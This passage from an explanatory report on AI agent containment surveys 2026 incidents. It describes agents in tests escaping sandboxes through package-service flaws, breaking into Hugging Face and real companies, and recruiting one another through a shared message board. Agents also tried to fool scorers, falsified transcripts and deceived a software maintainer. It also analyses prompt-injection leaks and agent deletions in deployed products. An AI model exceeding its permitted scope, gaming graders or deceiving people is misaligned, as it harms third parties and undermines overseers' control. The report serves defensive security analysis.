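The Rule of Two and Progent both leave some decisions to a person. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests that this protection is limited. Users approved about 93% of requests, and they paid less attention as requests accumulated. The approval rate alone doesn't show that they were careless, because most requests were probably harmless. Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more.

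Approval is therefore more useful when requests are rare. Claude Code's sandbox reduced requests by 84%, although this figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented. Similarly, only 6% of policy updates needed approval under Progent's check in its AgentDojo tests.

OpenAI recommends that approval requests show the proposed effect, the resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Even a careful reader can miss some attacks, though. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a draft email can contain data encoded in invisible characters. Approval before sending also can't undo an earlier disclosure through another route. And in the exercise where an attacker deceived an Anthropic employee into pasting in a malicious prompt, an approval request would have gone to that same employee.

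A classifier avoids human fatigue but still makes mistakes. The one in Claude Code's auto mode misses about one in six overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

An employee who had to check hundreds of the email agent's drafts a day would probably start approving them without reading closely. The shop might do better to let the agent send routine replies through a tool with fixed arguments, and to require an employee's approval only for refunds and other commitments.

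## How did agents get out of test environments?

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers. They usually turn off the filters that would block such work so that they can measure the model's full ability. Confinement then depends mostly on the surrounding system, and in 2026 it failed repeatedly. Agents in tests run by or for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations, and agents in a British government test tried to plant malicious code in public software. AISI told models in SandboxEscapeBench to break out of their containers, but these agents had no such instruction and were trying to complete other tasks.

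### OpenAI's package service

The most serious case involved ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. The agents had no direct internet connection. Because agents often need to install software packages, OpenAI also ran a copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, which fetched the packages they requested from the public internet.

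Artifactory's job was to contact outside servers, so it wasn't confined, and under Lampson's second rule the design depended on trusting it. It also had many functions besides fetching packages, and a flaw in any of them could become a flaw in the boundary.

Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get the files through Artifactory, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note on Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write to Artifactory, so they didn't need a software flaw to do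 this.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, with some help from the notes. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited another flaw, previously unknown, to become administrators of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way further into the network, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

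The run continued until the agents' traffic made the service unavailable on 4 July. Responders then discovered the intrusion and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the routes they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have triggered a faster response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't recognise the significance of the message board at the time.

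### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got out through Artifactory, a service it could still use and that had its own permission to connect.

OpenAI describes at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that its agents exploited in June and July. Willison (2026) reports that JFrog's release notes for the fixed version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff.

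Once outside, the agents looked for material about their tests on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They found users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data. They went from a single worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

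The agents also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies. They stored stolen material in one customer's account and launched part of the attack from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. Modal says its own isolation held.

On 19 July, agents also took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. One of the flaws they used was an already public one in the Linux kernel. They read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these were credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An operator who relies on such a tool has to include it in the trusted computing base and therefore protect it from the agents it monitors.

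An alert from that tool on the same day led OpenAI to the intrusion. Hugging Face had already announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI had asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day later. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI therefore did not learn of the breach until about a week after it happened.

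### The message board as a storage channel

OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research examined how the agents came to cooperate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never took part.

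Artifactory was acting as one of Lampson's storage channels, which can work even if every container is sound. After the July rebuild restricted how agents could use the service, they put their messages in folder names. The rebuild had left this form of the channel open, which fits Lampson's doubt that anyone could list all the channels in a system.

The channel also connected agents that ran at different times. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator rights. Starting each agent in a new container doesn't meet Lampson's requirement of forgetting between calls if the containers share persistent storage.

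Sharing discoveries made the agents more effective than they would have been alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. The messages also recruited agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack soon joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, compares this to a computer worm, because one agent's message can take over another agent, which can then pass the message on. An operator who estimates the risk from a thousand agents as if they were independent trials would miss this effect.

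Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on 7–13 July. Their inquiry did not cover the earlier signs during training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure or the company's own investigation. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report mentions.

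Wijk and colleagues' findings differ from OpenAI's account in two ways. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The researchers also found that many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible.

The accounts also differ about the records of what the agents did. OpenAI says that it saw attempts to falsify tool calls, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors used. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale. Both statements may be true if they refer to different records. Either way, a runtime monitor can't enforce a rule about tool calls if the agent can make one command look like another.

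### How training contributed

Agents got out through software flaws, but the model's behaviour determined whether an agent looked for them. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

Training had encouraged this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing its inputs and outputs. The agent instead broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received a reward. In one of the runs that produced the model behind most of the attack, OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training progressed.

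The agents that started the board with folder names came from a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier message board and internet access. This suggests that a hole in a training environment can do damage even after engineers close it, because the model may have learned to look for other holes.

That model was an internal prototype trained for persistence and for working with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Neither had OpenAI's usual filters for hacking requests, its product system prompt or its automatic review of risky tool calls. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that Codex's normal harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level.

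This is a large reduction, but the rate is still above zero. Roughly speaking, 1% of the 700 attackers would be seven agents, and a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. The reduction might be greater in practice, since fewer participants would also send fewer messages recruiting others.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The six runs belonged to three incidents, the earliest in April.

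All of the incidents involved test environments from Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a simulated computer. The prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access, but it set no limits on where to look. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access, so Claude didn't need to break through any boundary.

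In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In every run, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

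In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet connection was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

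The third incident involved an internal research model that couldn't reach its simulated target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the application had no connection to the test, it concluded that the application was real, and it stopped.

The newest model reacted best, but Anthropic warns that three different incidents don't amount to a controlled comparison. The research model stopped only after breaking into a stranger's system. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In at least two of the incidents, Claude turned to real targets after failing to reach the simulated one, so that rate depends partly on how often tests go wrong in this way. It doesn't measure how often Claude would attack real systems given the chance.

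Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model's alignment. This seems fair where the model believed what the operator had told it. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 went to greater lengths to publish its package than it should have, whatever it believed.

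The models had their normal safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic says these would have blocked the attacks. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

A model needs accurate information to judge well, and here the operator gave it false information. A network block would have worked even if Claude had believed that the internet was simulated. But the operator has to check that the block exists, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked thoroughly enough.

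### Irregular's tests for other developers

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models, like Anthropic's, had reached the internet from an Irregular test that was supposed to be isolated. Again, a fictional target had the name of a real website. A model exploited a basic flaw in the real site, then found and used credentials that let it operate the site. OpenAI attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration and says the model didn't use an unknown vulnerability to get out.

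Meta also attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular. One of Meta's models then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service, according to a statement quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed person who said it had changed the other company's internal systems.

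Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. In the Wall Street Journal report that Willison quotes, Google says the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Gemini stopped each time after determining that the company was real. Google had known about the break-ins since July but didn't think it needed to disclose them publicly because Gemini had caused no harm.

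OpenAI writes that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other developers "from the same testing environment". Four developers therefore depended on one supplier's configuration, and using different models did not protect them from an error in it. An operator who outsources a test adds the supplier to the trusted computing base, including staff and procedures the operator may never have examined.

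### Kimi K3

In another test, the security company Frontier Security used free sandbox software from AISI to evaluate Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the model got out of the sandbox but didn't try to break into other companies' websites. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) says the model went online, copied the benchmark's answers from the code-sharing site GitHub and read the solution.

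In *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, Callahan (2026) reports that Frontier blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blamed the tester's sandbox configuration. Both could have contributed. But Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 for anyone to download, and users can change how their own copies behave, so an operator has more reason to rely on the configuration than on any guardrails Moonshot might add.

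### Tests with internet access

AISI's own case differed because the agents had internet access by design. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, in which the agents had to break into simulated networks. AISI let them download tools from the internet so that they would have the resources of a skilled human attacker. It also turned off the developers' classifiers for hacking.

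In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Most came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project, created fake identities to support the change, and pressed a real maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it writes that the attempts sometimes came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being vigilant.

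AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained it within about an hour. The monitoring was general and not designed to follow the test as it ran.

Agents communicated across runs in this case too. One agent left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, along with accounts and other materials that later agents used. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The shared store here was the internet, which AISI couldn't rebuild or take offline.

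AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, and the virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems. But the agents still reached people and accounts AISI had meant to keep out of the test. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several off-limits systems, but it didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. The limit on internet use therefore depended on the models inferring what AISI wanted.

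A mistake in the prompt sometimes led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think this fully explains their behavior, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions. It now says containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its limits.

### Further cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents also misused internet access during training. Willison describes a report by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, who found that agents training on web research had exchanged thousands of messages by editing public wikis. Fortune (2026) reports that when moderators of one wiki, the German site DseWiki, began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site that the researchers linked to OpenAI. They took this as a sign that the company had found out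 and shut the agents down, but the evidence is indirect.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. In a statement that Willison quotes, it confirmed unauthorised edits by OpenAI agents, heavy traffic and some failed attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool. Three of the researchers behind the wiki report also say that in May OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby software.

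On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached public and non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the agent found a way to run its own instructions on the server without a password. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and tests after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access began.

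### Was it all misconfiguration?

The table classifies the cases by the four routes described earlier, though the statements about Irregular can make it seem that testers simply forgot to disconnect some computers. None of the cases clearly involved code that runs before the boundary applies.

| Case | Route | Model's safeguards | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Flaws in the package service; the service also misused as a message board | No hacking filters, product system prompt or automatic review | Intrusion into production systems; theft of private code and data |
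| OpenAI, its own infrastructure | Flaws in the package service and the Linux kernel | As above for the internal models | Control of part of the research infrastructure; theft of secrets |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Boundary left open | Safety training on; product classifiers and monitoring off | Intrusions at three organisations |
| OpenAI, Irregular test | Boundary left open | Reduced | Intrusion into one website |
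| Meta, Irregular test | Boundary left open | Unclear | Intrusion at one company |
| Google, Irregular test | Probably a boundary left open | Unclear | Intrusions at three companies |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Boundary left open, according to AISI | No relevant guardrails, according to Frontier | Copied the benchmark's answers |
| AISI's live-internet test | Permitted path misused | Hacking classifiers off | Attempted attack on public software; deception of real people |
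| OpenAI, public wikis | Permitted path misused | Model still in training | Unauthorised edits and traffic |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | Access to non-public government files |

Misconfiguration explains what happened in Irregular's tests and perhaps with Kimi K3, but not the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection as intended, and agents got out by finding flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. The shared login and the slow response made the incident worse, but correcting them wouldn't have removed those flaws. OpenAI had already removed the login from new workloads when agents got out again in July.

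A configuration error does not explain the main failure in AISI's test. AISI deliberately allowed the internet connection, and the network worked as configured. A more careful check of the configuration would have confirmed that the connection was open, but it would not have shown that the agents would use it to deceive a software maintainer.

These incidents can't show how often an agent in ordinary use would do the same, because the testers had weakened the models' usual safeguards in most of the cases where the settings are known. They are stronger evidence about the boundaries, since three different kinds (a package service, a supplier's network and a written list of targets) all failed while the agents were only trying to finish their tasks.

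## How have deployed agents leaked or overreached?

Agents in ordinary products usually run with the safeguards that testers switch off. In most published failures, data left through a connection the agent was allowed to use, or the agent deleted something its access let it delete, so it didn't need to break out of anything. Anthropic's May 2026 account of containment gives the causes of three failures with Claude, one of them in an exercise.

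### Uploads to an approved domain

Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reports that Prompt Armor found a leak in Claude Cowork in January 2026. Hidden text in a file got Claude to upload the user's other files to Anthropic's own domain with an attacker's key. The proxy that enforced the list of approved domains let the upload through because it checked only the request's destination, and Anthropic's domain was on the list.

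Anthropic's claim that model-level defences couldn't help, because there was nothing anomalous for them to catch, is only partly convincing. The instructions came from a file, as is usual in prompt injection, and a more resistant model might have ignored them. But the upload itself looked like normal traffic, and Anthropic points out that after such a leak the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

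To fix the problem, Anthropic put another proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the token issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the machine because the servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of other customers' programs.

The recipient rule in FIDES would have covered this leak if the policy treated the account, rather than the domain, as the recipient. A capability system would have stopped the attack earlier, because a program can't get a capability by reading a file, which is how Claude got the attacker's key. The new proxy has a similar effect for one service, because it accepts only the token given to the virtual machine.

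### Settings that ran before consent

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code in which code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct one, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings can define commands that run automatically, so a developer who opened a project only to review a proposed change could have run an attacker's command before being asked.

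The harness ran the command without the model's involvement, so neither better training nor a classifier for the model's tool calls would have made a difference.

Claude Code now waits for the user to accept the folder before it reads or runs the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. A user who declines is now protected from those settings, but one who accepts a malicious folder out of habit is still exposed.

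The missing integrity guarantee was that nothing in a folder can affect which commands run until the user approves the folder. The LLMbda theorem has this form, with the user's approval as the endorsement, but it would apply only if the startup code were written in the LLMbda language. A sandbox that started before the harness opened the project would have limited what the command could do, but the command would still have run.

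### The phishing exercise

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude Code sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The employee who started Claude Code had received the prompt in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague.

That is 96%, compared with about 0.1% for single attempts against Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark tests whether a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. In this exercise the user had typed the instructions, and Anthropic's model-level defences rely on the user's intent to decide what is suspicious. The exercise also repeated a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often Claude would comply with other prompts.

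Several defences outside the model would have missed this attack too. Progent and PACE derive an agent's rights from the user's request, and this request included the transfer. An integrity label would have marked the instruction as trusted. Stopping the attack requires a limit that doesn't depend on the user's request, such as a fixed rule that an organisation can add to Progent.

Besides egress control, Anthropic names a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files outside the project by default, so it doesn't set this boundary. Moving the credentials to an isolated component, like the vault in the seL4 example, would provide a boundary with a proof, though the proof wouldn't cover timing effects.

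The prompt remained a risk after the exercise. When someone posted it in Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread to detect any agent that picked up the prompt.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that can read a company's emails, chats and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs reported a flaw in it, now known as EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with private data and put some of the data into the web address of an image in its answer. The recipient's software would then load the image automatically, which sent the data out.

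*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, describes three defences that failed. A prompt-injection classifier didn't recognise the email as an attack. A filter that removed outside links missed the one used in this attack. A rule restricting images to approved domains allowed an address at a Microsoft service, which then made the outside request on Copilot's behalf. As with Cowork, the operator had approved a domain without considering everything a service there could do.

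Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and fixed it before Aim Labs published the details. Nobody is known to have exploited it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, notes similar attacks on a dozen other products and blames the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Meta warns against much the same combination in its Rule of Two.

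Leaks have continued despite fixes to individual flaws. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a leak that needed one click from the user. Two months later, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported another, which used malicious links and planted false entries in the assistant's memory.

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more leaks that needed no click, under the name ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code, and that a documented block on outbound traffic from the sandbox failed. Microsoft had fixed all three leaks by 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks. But the same team had found a similar flaw a year earlier, and Faisal (2026), in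 *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made."

FIDES's guarantee of explicit secrecy covers data copied into an image address or a link, but only if the monitor treats displaying an answer as sending a message. This is easy to overlook because the answer seems to stay on the user's screen. A fence could instead disable outside images and links once Copilot has read a stranger's email, though this would make some answers less useful. Preventing leaks through code requires a network boundary that works as documented.

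### ChatGPT's code environment

Check Point Research reported in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) that the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code had a hidden path to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could use this path to leak a user's messages and uploaded files.

Check Point later found that data from one ChatGPT customer's account could reach another's. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, each task ran in its own container, but data could pass between containers because they all got their software packages through an internal copy of Artifactory, the service that agents in OpenAI's tests turned into a message board. Check Point calls the attack a "coerced insider" because the attacker persuades an agent to cooperate instead of exploiting a software vulnerability.

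Noninterference between customers would rule out this channel. If the policy allowed every container to exchange data with the package service, the seL4 theorem could not have blocked the channel, but the policy graph would have contained a path from one customer to another. A simple automatic check could have found that path before anyone used the product. The theorem would also cover the outbound path reported in March, except for timing channels, if the policy gave the containers no connection to the internet.

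### Deleted data

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, described a 30-hour outage and said that the call that deleted the database also destroyed the backups.

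PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one environment, but this one covered the whole account. Deletions through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but those through its programming interface took effect immediately.

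Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the call only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disaster recovery. The company has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to backups.

Nobody had asked Claude to delete anything, so it could have declined to make the call. But Railway's interface required only a valid token, which the agent had. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Abdelwahab focuses more on how agents misjudge their tasks. However, Railway mostly changed its own systems, which supports Crane's view.

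An integrity guarantee fits this case. A token limited to the test environment would have protected the production database whatever the agent did, assuming that Railway enforces the limits correctly. The proofs about prompt injection would not have helped, because neither account mentions an attacker, and Dongol's framework doesn't cover damage that leaks nothing. The 48-hour delay offers a weaker but useful guarantee that a deletion can be reversed for two days, as long as somebody notices it and the agent can't remove the delay.

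Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports two later cases. In September, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. It misjudged where the copy ended because of a Windows junction, a folder that links to another folder. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. The professor recovered them because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach.

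In the September case, a sandbox that allowed writing only to the test copy would have enforced the instruction. The sandbox would also have to follow links before checking permissions. Anthropic warns that with the reverse order, a link inside an authorised folder can lead outside it.

### A flaw in runc

Container software can fail without any mistake by a model or its operator. CNCF warns that a flaw in runc affects a large part of the industry because so many container tools rely on it. In 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model found a new one. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6 · opencontainers/runc* traces it to two steps in preparing a container. Earlier steps restricted file lookups to the container's own file system, but these two did not, so a link in a container image could lead runc to write to the host's files. Claude and a security firm rated the flaw high in severity, while runc's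 maintainer rated it medium.

Like Tymshare's compiler, runc used its own rights on a name that someone else supplied. The safe lookups resemble WASI's, which start from a folder the program already holds. If runc had held only a capability to the container's folder during those two steps, it could not have followed the link to the host. A virtual machine around the container would have protected the physical machine unless the hypervisor also failed.

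### Are custom components the weakest?

Anthropic concludes from its own failures that the software a company builds itself is often its weakest layer. Cowork's proxy and the startup flaws in Claude Code fit this pattern. The phishing exercise isn't evidence either way, because no component malfunctioned.

Another case supports Anthropic's conclusion, though Anthropic disputes that it was a security problem. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin got around Cowork's isolation on Windows through a service Anthropic had built. The service did not sufficiently check the requests it accepted. Anthropic rejected the report in March because an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the user's computer, and it did not include the case in its May account.

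A later escape involved both kinds of component. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* describes SharedRoot, which Accomplish AI disclosed in July. A flaw in the Linux kernel inside Cowork's virtual machine let the agent's code take full control of the machine. Cowork had also connected it to the Mac's whole file system, relying on the Linux kernel to keep ordinary programs away from the connection. The agent could therefore read and change files outside the shared folder. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 users were exposed.

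Anthropic closed the SharedRoot report without a direct fix, but the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. In May, Anthropic had written that Cowork's original design exposed only two folders on the host, the shared folder and Claude's settings folder. A guarantee like seL4's would have covered SharedRoot, because it treats the whole guest system, including its kernel, as untrusted. Its policy would have had to list the Mac's entire file system among the guest's rights, and a reviewer could have objected to that entry.

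Standard components do fail, including runc, the Linux kernel and the hypervisors in earlier tests. Replacing custom software with standard software would not always help. A mature proxy configured to allow Anthropic's domain would have let the same upload through, because the mistake was in deciding what to allow. Standard components don't come with a rule for which account belongs to the user, so someone has to write one, and Anthropic's remedy was another custom proxy.

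Anthropic's evidence also comes from only one company, and the way people report flaws may skew it. A researcher who finds a flaw in gVisor would normally report it to gVisor's developers, whereas a flaw in Cowork's proxy can only go to Anthropic. Mature components also had many flaws fixed before any agent used them, which is a good reason to prefer them.

The wider public record is no more representative. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security products for AI, and a count of known failures can't give a failure rate. Owners are also more likely to notice a missing database than a leak. Researchers found the leaks from Cowork, Copilot and ChatGPT all by looking for them.

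## What remains for the model to do?

A boundary determines only which actions are possible, and most actions that make an agent useful can also do harm. This weakens the case for treating the model as untrusted and leaving confinement entirely to the surrounding system, even though a tighter boundary would have blocked the harmful action or limited the damage in many of the failures so far.

An approved destination can receive the wrong data, as the Cowork leak showed. In a similar case from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), an agent must send a status summary to an approved service, and hidden instructions tell it to send a secret file there too. Removing the service from the approved list would stop the leak but also block the summary.

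Security tests have the same difficulty, because an attack that is legitimate against a simulated target can be a crime against a real one. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) points out that network access to a machine doesn't authorise an attack on it. A written list of permitted targets constrains an agent only once someone turns it into network routes and permissions.

### An agent that merges code

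Suppose an online shop lets an agent merge proposed changes into the main copy of its website's source code. An automatic process then installs the merged code on the public servers. The agent runs in its own virtual machine, can contact only the service that stores the code, and has a token that works only for this project. It has no direct access to the public servers or the customer database.

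Someone proposes a change that makes the order page faster but also removes a check, which would let any customer see other customers' orders by altering the order number in the web address. The agent merges it, and the shop's servers start exposing private data. The sandbox and the token worked correctly, and the agent did only what the shop had authorised it to do.

The agent may have obeyed hidden text in the proposal, overlooked the missing check or introduced the flaw deliberately, but the code service receives the same request in each case. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes this problem for system calls, where a file write looks the same to the kernel whether it results from sound reasoning or from a false entry that an attacker planted in the agent's memory.

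A guarantee like seL4's integrity theorem would still be useful here. The policy would show that the agent can change the code and that the code controls the servers, so a reviewer could see how much the agent can affect. But the theorem would not rule out the merge, because the policy permits it.

Agents can't yet be trusted to get such changes right. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test with 105 programming tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The best combination of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time. The other 76.2% includes code that didn't work, so it isn't a rate of insecure code, and newer models may do better.

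The shop could add several checks. Automatic tests would catch any problem that someone had thought to test for. A proof could rule out one customer ever seeing another's orders, but somebody would first have to state that requirement. If an employee had to approve each merge, the agent could only propose changes. A second model could review changes instead, but the shop would then rely on that model's judgement. A delay before installation would help only if somebody noticed the flaw in time.

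A person or a model still has to judge whatever the stated requirements leave out. *Faramesh* (2026), which presents a system for authorising agents' actions, acknowledges that no such system can guarantee that the intent behind an action is correct unless it either makes the interpretation of meaning part of the trusted computing base or controls the agent's reasoning.

### Wider access

Let A be the set of action sequences that a boundary allows, and H the set of harmful ones. A perfect boundary restricts the agent to A, so the harm it can still do is in A ∩ H. If the operator widens A to a larger set A′, then

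A ∩ H ⊆ A′ ∩ H

so wider access never removes a harmful possibility and usually adds some. Sequences matter here because harmless steps can combine into a harmful one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a confidential document and may also send messages outside the company.

An ideal policy would remove only H from A, but nobody can write a formula for H, just as nobody can write one for a harmful email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concedes this, even though it argues for enforcing security outside the model.

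The table shows how the division changes as the shop gives its coding agent more access. It assumes that the boundary works perfectly.

| The agent may | The boundary rules out | What depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
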